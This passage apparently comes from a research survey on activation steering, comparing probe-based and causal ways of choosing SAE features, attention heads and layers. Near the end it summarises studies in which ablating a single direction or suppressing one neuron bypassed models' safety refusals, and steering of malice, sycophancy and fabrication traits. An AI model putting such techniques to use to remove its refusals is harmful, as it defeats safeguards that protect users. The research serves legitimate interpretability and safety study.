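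Both procedures can drop difficult concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen choose from all combinations of features and tags, so a tag without a good feature never enters the results, whereas AXBENCH's average for each layer includes all 500 of that layer's concepts. Someone demonstrating that SAE features can steer may choose topics that the dictionary represents well, but someone who needs to change one particular behaviour doesn't have that choice. Neither result shows how often a suitable feature will exist. A direct comparison would have both rules choose features for the same fixed list of concepts.

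### Attribution compared with detection scores

Computing the output score requires an intervention on every candidate feature, which takes about six seconds per feature on Arad and colleagues' hardware. Attribution is faster because one backward pass per prompt gives estimates for all the features. Guo and colleagues, who proved that observational scores don't determine the effect of an edit, also compared these scores with attribution experimentally. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. They tested eleven tasks with short answers, such as capitals, antonyms and sums, and measured the log-probability of the right answer. They selected features on about 7,000 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

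Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by FDFI, a detection-based importance score that allows for correlations between features, barely changes that probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raises it to 0.403, although this edit is only a quarter as large as the first. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so the totals are better evidence.

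| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Right sign for ablation: gradient | Right sign: probe | Advantage of attribution over probe coefficients | Advantage over FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.51 | −0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.31 | 0.21 |

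The first column of figures compares two predictions of the effect of a small step along a feature's decoder direction. The probe's slope implied an effect tens of times larger than the attribution did, and the attribution was right. For steps of a quarter of the reading's standard deviation, the attribution's prediction was closer to the measured effect for all 380 pairs of feature and task.

Larger steps matter more for steering. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, attribution still had the right sign for nearly all pairs. At five times that size, its error was more than half of its own value for most pairs. AXBENCH's steering factors run from 0.2 to 5 times the highest activation, so attribution is a fair guide at the lower end of that range but a poor one at the upper end.

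The sign columns cover ablations of single features. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, so their probe can score below the 50% expected from guessing. For 29% to 37% of the pairs in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect where attribution predicted a real one, mostly because the probe reads only the last token. This happened for 4% of the pairs in Llama. The low percentages therefore include both missing predictions and wrong ones. Probes that averaged over all tokens missed far fewer features but still overstated the effects.

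Guo and colleagues tested which score ranked the feature with the largest measured steering effect first among those FDFI had selected for each task. Across the four models, attribution did so in 16 of 28 cases, FDFI in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. They then used each score to choose up to ten features per task and ablated them together. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task. The last two columns of the table give the average difference in effect, in standard deviations of the log-probability. FDFI did better than attribution on Gemma-2-2B, so a detection-based score can sometimes choose the more influential set.

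In all of these comparisons, a feature counts as better the more it changes the probability of one answer, in either direction. Attribution estimates exactly this change, so the comparisons favour it, much as counting tokens from L favours the output score. A feature that disrupts the model's answers in general would also do well. Guo and colleagues didn't judge longer texts, so their experiments don't show whether attribution would choose features that steer a whole reply towards a concept and keep it readable.

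### Explaining a probe instead of the model

Attribution has these advantages only if it describes the language model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, attributed the output of a probe instead. They trained probes on the SAE features of GPT-2 Small to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To find the features responsible for the probes' predictions, they used SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one contributes on average. Then they raised each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the gap between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

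For a linear probe, the size of a feature's SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the feature's effect. For a probe with a small hidden layer, the correlation was 0.28. The correlations for the direction of the effect were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. In the second probe, SHAP and two gradient-based attribution methods correlated more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80). This isn't evidence that the features matter to GPT-2, because all three methods explain the probe and none accounts for GPT-2's later layers.

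The linear probe's plain weights predicted the direction of a feature's effect much better, with a correlation of 0.41. Detection therefore gave some indication of direction, which was lost in the average SHAP values, probably for a statistical reason. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation on 2,000 test reviews and its mean on 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly chance and can easily reverse the sign of an informative weight. SHAP values for individual reviews avoid the averaging, but among features active in the review, they correlated only weakly with the direction of the effect, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other probe.

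### Choosing many features at once

A behaviour such as toxicity may involve many features, so several methods steer with a hundred or more. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) examines four detection-based ways of ranking them. Diffmean ranks features by how much their mean activation differs between texts with and without the behaviour. SAIF ranks them by how much more often they are active in texts with the behaviour, and STA uses both measures. SpARE uses the mutual information between a feature's activation and the behaviour. The steering vector is the sum of the top k features' decoder directions, each multiplied by that feature's mean activation.

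As the number of steered features, k, rose from 100 to 1,500, the success rate first increased and then levelled off or fell. In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the top 100. With 32 draws, a few might beat the top 100 even if the ranking were informative, so this shows only that the ranking isn't optimal.

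Liu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features with similar decoder directions. Some of these features may be active often and rank high, while others rank low even though adding their directions would have much the same effect. Liu and colleagues' method goes down the ranking and, for each feature it accepts, also includes the features with the most similar decoder directions from a larger pool of candidates, with less weight for less similar features.

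They tested this on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B with three tasks: resolving conflicts between sources of knowledge, changing the sentiment of a text, and making a text less toxic. The neighbours improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, but the gains were usually small, with a median of 1.2 percentage points and a maximum of 4.5. Similarity seems to matter, because replacing the neighbours with random features from the same pool lowered success on the toxicity task in Gemma-2-2B by 2 to 6 points.

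The choice of ranking made more difference than the neighbours. For sentiment in Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 45% with STA and 66% with SpARE, compared with 38% without steering. In five of the six combinations of model and task, the best of the four rankings beat an ordinary difference in means and a probe direction, although picking the best ranking after seeing the results favours the SAEs. The probe steered better than the difference in means in four of the six combinations, unlike in most comparisons of the two.

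These results show that detection can find useful sets of features, even when some members look irrelevant. For example, in the toxicity task for Gemma-2-2B, the feature that Diffmean ranked third is described as relating to medical test results. None of the four rankings is based on the effect of intervening on a feature, so the experiments don't show whether output scores or attribution would have chosen better sets.

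### Features that match a direction but are never active

Someone who already has a direction for a concept can look for the SAE feature whose decoder direction is most similar to it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this matching in a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and keeps 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs on its activations and counted a true feature as found if some SAE feature had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

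In a well-trained SAE, all 22 true features had a matching SAE feature, but two of the matches were never active in 500 inputs that contained the true feature, despite similarities above 0.999. In a poorly trained SAE, 3 of the 18 matches were never active in such inputs. Bal's abstract puts this share at up to 77%, but that figure comes from an earlier run of the poorly trained SAE and includes the closest SAE feature for all 22 true features, most of which had similarities below 0.9.

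The failures in the well-trained SAE have a geometric cause. The network saves space by storing some pairs of features as opposite directions. An SAE feature that points along one of these directions is almost perfectly aligned with both if the sign is ignored. But SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE feature is active for only one member of the pair. Reading or ablating it therefore reveals nothing about the other member.

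Although the SAE feature is useless as a detector here, pushing it below zero steers very well towards that member, because this subtracts the feature's decoder direction. For five such pairs, this changed the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the others on average, although ablation had no effect.

Bal also used 83 concepts to audit an SAE for GPT-2. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features was never active when its concept was present. A few SAE features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so being the closest feature is weak evidence of a match if the similarity is low. Before steering with a matched feature, a researcher needs to check the size and sign of the similarity. Before ablating it, they also need to check that it is active when the concept is present.

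## Does choosing heads, neurons or layers by causal tests give better steering?

Steering a model through one of its parts means choosing the part as well as the direction. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total, and many more neurons. As with directions and features, a researcher can rank these parts by how well their activations predict a behaviour or by how much changing those activations affects it.

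### Ranking heads by probe accuracy and by patching

For Inference-Time Intervention, Li and colleagues steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. *REAL* (2025) describes this selection method as widely adopted.

All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so if an early layer writes information there about whether a statement is true, many later heads will probably pick up some of it. Probes can then detect truth even in the outputs of heads that don't affect the answer.

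In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) instead chose heads by activation patching. They studied in-context learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and the model applies the same rule to a new word. They wanted to find the heads that carry the information about which task it is.

They first run the model on such prompts and average each head's output at the last token. Then they shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task, and run the model again. In this second run they replace one head's output with its average from the first run and measure

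effect = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, nothing replaced)

For example, if the replacement raised the probability of "dirty" as the opposite of "clean" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's effect on that prompt would be 0.15. They average each head's effect over prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they keep the ten heads with the highest average effects, out of 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task. To steer, they add it to the residual stream at layer 9.

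| What they add to GPT-J | Accuracy with shuffled examples | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average activation of a whole layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

These averages cover six tasks and include only words that the model gets right when it sees ten proper examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

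So ten heads chosen by patching can supply most of what the model needs to start a task. The table compares these heads with a whole layer's average activation, which includes everything else the prompts have in common, so it doesn't show that probes would have chosen worse heads.

Todd and colleagues also selected heads with one intervention and steered with another. The patching test replaces a single head's output, while steering adds the sum of ten heads' outputs at one layer. The heads selected by patching worked well for steering here, but this isn't always the case.

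### Causal tracing didn't find the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps to change that fact. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. They then copy the MLP outputs at one token and a few neighbouring layers from the original run into the noisy one.

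Suppose this brings the probability of "Seattle" back up to 0.47. The tracing effect, as a share of what the noise removed, is

(0.47 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.469 / 0.922 ≈ 0.51

An effect of 1 would mean that those layers restored the fact completely, and 0 that copying them made no difference.

For the edits, they mainly used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They applied it at nine layers to 652 facts that GPT-J got right, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. If tracing finds the right place to edit, editing a fact should work better at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact.

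The tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success. The edited layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had few differences to predict among the others. The last layer's low score probably accounts for most of the 94.7%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points when Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain.

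The relationship was strongest when the edit closely resembled the tracing test. This edit fine-tuned the model to give the true answer to the noisy prompt. Even then, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variance than the layer did.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override the information a model has accumulated at other layers. An edit optimised to produce a certain answer may therefore succeed at many layers that had little to do with the original answer. They conclude that finding where a model carries a fact and finding where to change it are separate problems.

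These experiments tested permanent weight changes on short factual prompts, so they don't show how often the same thing happens with steering. Tracing was also useful for drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### Why one causal test can't stand in for another

A small example shows how the best site can depend on the intervention. Suppose a model has three units, A, B and C, and its output is

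min(1, A + B) + 3C

where min takes the smaller of the two values. On an ordinary prompt, A and B are both 1 and C is 0, so the output is 1. On a corrupted prompt all three are 0, and so is the output.

| Unit | Copy its ordinary value into the corrupted run | Set it to 0 in the ordinary run | Add 1 to it in the ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +3 |

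Patching picks A and B, because either one alone can restore the output. Ablation picks nothing, because when A or B is removed the other maintains the output, and C is already 0. But only steering with C can raise the output above 1. Patching can't reveal this because C has the same value on both prompts, so copying it changes nothing. Steering often pushes a unit to values it never takes on the patching prompts, so a real model could well have units like C.

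*HydraHead* (2026) patches in the opposite direction, copying a head's output from a corrupted run into an ordinary one. It treats a large drop in the right answer's lead as a sign that the model depends on that head. In the example, this would give A an effect of 0 instead of 1. In a real model, other components may also compensate for a missing head.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranks heads by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of restoring one head's output in a corrupted prompt. It separately measures what happens when sets of heads are removed while the model processes ordinary prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, attribution patching and full patching largely agreed on which heads had the biggest effects, but agreed less on the order of all the heads. Attribution patching is therefore good enough to find the top heads for patching, but it doesn't measure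 the effect of a different intervention, such as removing heads.

### Heads that work in one format and heads that work in several

The result of a causal test can also depend on the format of the prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' patching method with heads chosen for what they represent. It used seven tasks, including antonyms and plurals, and presented each one in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice formats.

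For the second set of heads, they measured the cosine similarity between each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scores highly if its outputs are more alike when two prompts share a task than when they don't, whatever the prompts' format. Like probing, this is a detection-based criterion, because it uses recorded activations and involves no intervention.

In four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, the two top-20 lists had at most four heads in common. Longer lists overlapped more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, whereas two random lists would share about 10. Some of this overlap may arise because both kinds of head are common in the same layers.

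Opiełka and colleagues then built a vector from each set, as Todd and colleagues had done, and added it while the model read a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms and French translations. The model normally responded with a translation. For example, given "salty", Llama-3.1-70B assigned 49% probability to the start of the French word and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table gives the token whose probability each antonym vector raised most.

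| Format of the prompts used to make the vector | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

In the wider results too, the heads chosen by patching steered more strongly when the formats matched, while those chosen by the similarity score usually had a smaller effect, but one that changed less from one format to another. Copying activations between formats during patching didn't help, because it identified the same heads.

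Detection-based selection has an advantage here, probably because the similarity score directly rewards consistency across formats. The patching score rewards a large effect on the next token, which a head can achieve partly by carrying information about the language or layout of the answer.

### Steering when the logit lens can't find the answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected to find tasks where the answer was readable inside the model but steering failed. The study covers 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf computes a function vector at each layer by subtracting the mean residual-stream activation on prompts with incorrect examples from the mean on prompts with correct ones, rather than by summing selected heads.

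Nadaf tests decoding by applying the logit lens to every layer of the unsteered model, with no examples in the prompt. A task counts as decodable if, at some layer, the right token is among the ten highest-scoring on more than 10% of the questions. It counts as steerable if adding the vector gives the right answer more than 10% of the time.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
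| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Decoding and steering both worked in most of the 72 combinations of task and model. "Decodable but not steerable" occurred three times, always in Mistral models. For one of the three, reversing a text's sentiment, Nadaf used a different decoding measure and says it inflates the result. "Steerable but not decodable" occurred ten times. The clearest example is naming a country's capital in the base Llama model, where steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens found the right token on at most 5.6% of questions.

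Some of this gap may come from the scoring. The logit lens is scored on the first token of the answer, but for most tasks steering seems to count as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens. When the task was to give a word's first letter, the base Llama model reached 36% accuracy with steering. Yet when Nadaf applied the logit lens to the steered model, the right token was in the top ten at most 3.5% of the time at any layer. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the model must often have produced something else before the letter or written the letter with a different token.

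A trained probe might also detect information that the logit lens misses. The logit lens can read a concept only if it lies along the directions that the output matrix uses for the answer's tokens. Suppose an early layer stores "Paris" along one direction, and a later layer moves it to the direction that produces the word. The logit lens would find nothing at the early layer, but a probe could learn the first direction. The vector may also carry the instruction to name a capital rather than any particular city, which a probe for the task could detect but a search for "Paris" would miss. Each vector is the average difference between two groups of prompts, so projecting activations onto it may well tell the groups apart.

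Nadaf didn't train any probes, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The three cases out of 72 therefore don't show that directions with a high AUROC nearly always steer. But the ten opposite cases are a reason for caution about selecting targets by the tokens they promote. Even vectors with over 90% steering accuracy usually gave meaningless tokens under the logit lens, so screening with it would have discarded some of the best vectors.

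The best layers for steering can also differ from the ones patching identifies. For three tasks on Llama, steering worked best at a layer between 2 and 8. Nadaf also patched the residual stream between runs steered with vectors from different prompt templates, and on Llama this recovered accuracy at layers 12 to 18. These ranges don't overlap, although Nadaf describes the two sets of layers as overlapping substantially. Models of this size have only 32 to 42 layers, so it is practical to steer at each layer and measure the result, as Nadaf did, instead of using patching to choose.

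### A correctness signal that didn't improve reasoning

For some behaviours, changing the heads, the layer and the method for finding the direction may all fail to help. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. The model must combine six numbers to reach a target, writing out each step and backtracking when a path fails. It solves 71% of the puzzles. Because the rules are exact, the researchers can calculate after every step whether the target is still reachable.

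Probes could predict from the activations whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. Nwadike and colleagues then built steering directions from probes, from differences in means, and by training a vector directly to raise the probability of a correct final answer. The last method chooses the direction based on how the edit affects the answer.

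None of the steering directions reliably helped. In one set of comparisons, different numbers of attention heads were steered on 256 puzzles. The difference in means corrected at most five answers and made four correct ones wrong. The directly trained vector corrected five and made three wrong, and the probe direction, applied to all the heads, corrected three and made seven wrong. About 74 answers were wrong without steering, so even the best settings corrected few of them. These counts can't rule out a benefit of one or two percentage points, but they rule out a large one in these settings.

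Choosing the heads where the correct and incorrect groups were furthest apart didn't help either. In tests on 512 puzzles, these heads did no better overall than random ones. Nwadike and colleagues also steered the residual stream and the MLPs, reversed the directions and varied the strength, but found no consistent gain. Steering at more points in the solution mostly spoiled more answers. The researchers did not try heads chosen by patching.

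The failure of the directly trained vector suggests that the probe's focus on detection isn't the only problem. The vector may have failed because its training kept the earlier steps of the solution fixed, whereas in the steering test the model wrote new ones. A simpler reason may be that each puzzle needs different numbers and operations, which a fixed vector can hardly supply, even if it points exactly along the difference between good and bad solutions.

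### Comparing heads chosen by probes with heads chosen by effect

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026, *COMPASS*) improved mathematical answers in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters by using a correctness direction. They asked each model for a short answer without an explanation, and sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly. For each head, the direction is the difference between the head's mean activations for the two groups at the last token of the prompt.

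They choose the heads by an estimated effect on the first token of the reply. In one case, correct replies tended to start with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. Suppose "To" begins 60% of the correct replies and 20% of the incorrect ones, and the dollar sign begins 10% and 50%. The differences, +0.4 and −0.4, serve as weights. If steering a head would raise the logit of "To" by 0.5 and that of the dollar sign by 0.1, its score is

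0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16

Steering the highest-scoring heads raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 16 percentage points on average. The steered models often began with "To" and wrote a short derivation before answering, so the direction seems to make a model work through the problem instead of answering immediately. This may be why steering helped here but not in the number puzzle, where the model already writes out every step.

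Dutta and colleagues also tested Inference-Time Intervention. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6% and Qwen3-4B's from 53.8% to 30.6%. The choice of heads may be only part of the reason, because this baseline also steered along the probe's direction, which had done worse than the difference in means in Li and colleagues' experiments. However, Dutta and colleagues report that heads chosen without regard to their effect, including random ones, gave no reliable benefit.

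A replication in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) separates the effect of the choice of heads from that of the direction more clearly. It chose heads by probe accuracy but steered each one along its difference in means, and tuned the number of heads and the steering strength. The best head in its Llama model had a probe accuracy of 78.5%, yet steering the selected heads produced no gain. A head with an accurate probe therefore isn't necessarily useful for steering, even with the kind of direction that usually steers better.

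The score in *COMPASS* is only a rough causal estimate because it leaves out all the layers between a head and the output, but this may matter less than one would expect. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) used a similar shortcut to choose heads for resolving conflicts between instructions, then replaced it with a gradient that includes the later layers, and steering worked about equally well with both. Steering only the heads not selected by the shortcut did worse than steering a random half of all heads, and in some settings worse than no steering.

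For longer replies, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose heads by how much each head mediates the difference between two contrasting responses, such as one in verse and one in prose. They tested refusal, sycophancy and changes of style in three language models, and report better steering than with probe-based selection when they steered only a few heads. The selection method should matter most in that case, because a larger set of heads is more likely to include the influential ones under any ranking.

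## For which behaviours do detection and control come apart?

Braun and colleagues found that well-separated behaviours were easier to steer, but this relationship is less consistent across behaviours more varied than their two-choice questions. One direction can both detect and control a behaviour, but a nearly perfect detector can also have no effect or make things worse when used for steering. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the label describes what the model is about to do or something else, such as a fact about the prompt.

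### Formatting, refusal and character traits

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares two behaviours in the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-2B-it. Detection and control coincide for one of them, JSON formatting. When asked for JSON, the model always puts code-block markers around it, unless the prompt forbids them, in which case it never does.

The output matrix has one row per token, and each row is the direction that promotes that token. Galeone and colleagues took the row for an opening brace, subtracted the row for the code-block marker, and scaled the result to length 1. Readings along this direction separated the two kinds of prompt. Adding 3.5 times the direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every reply, and the replies were still valid JSON with correct answers. None of 100 random directions had this effect, nor did any of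 ten directions built from unrelated pairs of tokens.

This agreement is almost guaranteed, because in the last few layers the projection onto the direction is close to the difference between the two tokens' logits. It therefore measures the choice the model is about to make, and adding the direction changes the same two logits. The difference in means between the two kinds of prompt gave a nearly perpendicular direction, but Galeone and colleagues don't report whether that direction steers the model.

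Refusal is a less trivial case. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computed the difference between the models' mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Ablating that direction largely stopped the models from refusing. Galeone and colleagues also point to *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Suppressing one neuron bypassed the models' refusals, and the same neuron detected harmful prompts about as well as a model trained for that purpose.

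In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used difference-in-means directions both to monitor and to steer character traits, including malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They computed each direction from the model's replies under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Adding the direction made new replies show more of the trait, and subtracting it made them show less.

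The monitoring test projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the trait's vector, before the model had written anything. The result correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the reply showed the trait. Most of this correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, and the correlation was weaker among prompts of the same kind. The vectors are therefore better for detecting that a prompt encourages a trait than for ranking similar prompts.

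In the refusal and persona studies, researchers used labels to compute one candidate direction per layer (and, for refusal, per token position), then chose among them by testing their effect on the model. The directions that both detect and control these behaviours had therefore already been selected for their causal effect.

In a November 2025 comparison of many behaviours, steering worked well for personality traits but not for imitations of public figures. This may be because imitating a particular person requires facts and phrases that change from one reply to the next, which a fixed direction can't supply.

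### Questions about things that don't exist

The second behaviour Galeone and colleagues study is making up answers to questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" They used 50 such questions and 50 about real entities. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, yet Gemma 2-2B-it made up an answer for about 70% of the invented entities.

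Part of what the probe detects may be unfamiliar spelling. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, is enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. But one attention head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model does seem to encode how much information it has about a name.

Galeone and colleagues built two detectors, one of them hand-picked, and compared them with a refusal direction, which should make the model decline to answer. They made both the hand-picked detector and the refusal direction by averaging rows of the output matrix for tokens that might open a cautious or a confident reply.

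| Direction | AUROC for invented entities | Cosine with the refusal direction | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, invented minus real | 1.000 | −0.06 | more made-up answers |
| Hand-picked detector | about 1 | 0.12 | made-up answers fall from about 70% to 40% |
| Refusal direction | about 0.7 | 1 | more refusals |

The difference in means detects the behaviour perfectly, but adding it steers the model the wrong way. Galeone and colleagues think it mostly captures differences in prompt structure. The model's tendency to repeat names may also contribute to the steering failure. After the Norlandia question, the logit lens at the last layer gives the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99%. Adding the difference in means may therefore make the model more likely to start its reply with the invented name, and such a reply will probably continue with made-up information.

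Adding the hand-picked detector increased refusals more than the paper's title suggests. In a test with 20 invented entities, it raised refusals from 12 to 17, while adding the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector raised them to 16. Rotating the detector 15° towards the refusal direction gave 18. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Galeone and colleagues then tried the rotated direction on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as a treaty that never existed. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. They didn't run the unrotated detector on these questions, so the test doesn't show that the rotation helped.

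### What the angle between two directions measures

The hand-picked detector and the refusal direction have a cosine of 0.12, an angle of about 83°. Galeone and colleagues found cosines from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models from three families. They treat this consistency as a sign of how language models are organised, but the token lists may explain most of it.

| Direction | Tokens added | Tokens subtracted |
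|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked detector | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal direction | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

"I" has a plus sign in both directions, "The" has a minus sign in both, and "It" has opposite signs. Suppose that the output rows of different tokens were perpendicular and equally long. The detector gives each token a weight of 1/5 and the refusal direction gives each a weight of 1/4, so the cosine would be

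(1 + 1 − 1) × (1/5 × 1/4) / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) = 0.05 / 0.447 ≈ 0.11

Real output rows are not exactly perpendicular, so this is only a rough estimate, but the token lists alone would give nearly the reported value. Galeone and colleagues used the same lists for every model. The cosine was also almost identical before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200), as expected if tuning barely changes the output matrix. The difference in means doesn't depend on token lists, so its failure to steer is better evidence of a gap between detection and control.

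Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine between a behaviour's detector and its control direction doesn't predict whether the behaviour can be steered. When they built the two directions for JSON separately, the cosine was near zero, as it was for invented entities, yet JSON formatting can be steered perfectly. The two detectors of invented entities are also nearly perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of 0.11, so the result depends on which detector is used. Models with similar cosines also behave differently. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma 2-9B made up answers and resisted steering.

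Instead of using the angle, one could check whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The direction that steers JSON detects it with an AUROC of about 1, while the refusal direction detects invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This check may be a better indicator than the angle, but it requires a direction that already steers, and two behaviours are too few to test it.

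### A distinction in the prompt that doesn't affect the choice

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) detected a property of the prompt and tried to use it to change a decision. They studied the realization effect, in which people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and less after a loss they have settled.

They computed a difference in means at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, another small Google model, from 756 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described an outcome as settled and the other described it as still open. The settled version had the higher reading along this difference in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that also asked the model to make a risky choice.

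The model had to choose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Walsh and Barkett steered at five strengths, four towards "settled" and one towards "open". The median change in both answers was zero at all five strengths. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or "open", so reversing the steering direction didn't reverse its effect.

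The model's unsteered choices already suggested this result. Within pairs, the difference in the reading correlated at only 0.07 with the difference in wager and 0.00 with the difference in risk level. The direction detected how the prompt described the outcome, but the model's choices hardly depended on that description. Scoring the direction against those choices rather than the wording would have cast doubt on it before any steering.

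The edit may also have been too weak or in the wrong place, since Walsh and Barkett changed only one layer and only the last token. When they asked the model whether an outcome was settled, steering raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0% to just 19.8%. Without steering, the model answered correctly only 52% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that one direction failed in one setting, and doesn't rule out controlling risk-taking in another way.

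### Detecting a wrong medical answer without correcting it

A label can also describe whether an answer is right. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer multiple-choice medical questions ten times each, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", because the model could usually answer the question. Such errors look like good candidates for steering, since the model doesn't need new knowledge to avoid them.

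The detector was fairly weak. A probe on the last token of a finished answer separated overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". Liu describes the 71.6% in the abstract as balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but the paper's own figure for balanced accuracy is 62.3%. A probe that separated overthinking from correct answers did better, at 81.5%.

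Liu then tried 29 ways of adding a fixed direction or a combination of directions, on 1,273 new questions. These methods included differences in means, probe weights, edits at several layers, and vectors taken from the end of the prompt. Accuracy changed by between −12.1 and +1.8 percentage points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. The largest loss came from steering towards the average correct answer. Nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B each changed accuracy by less than one point.

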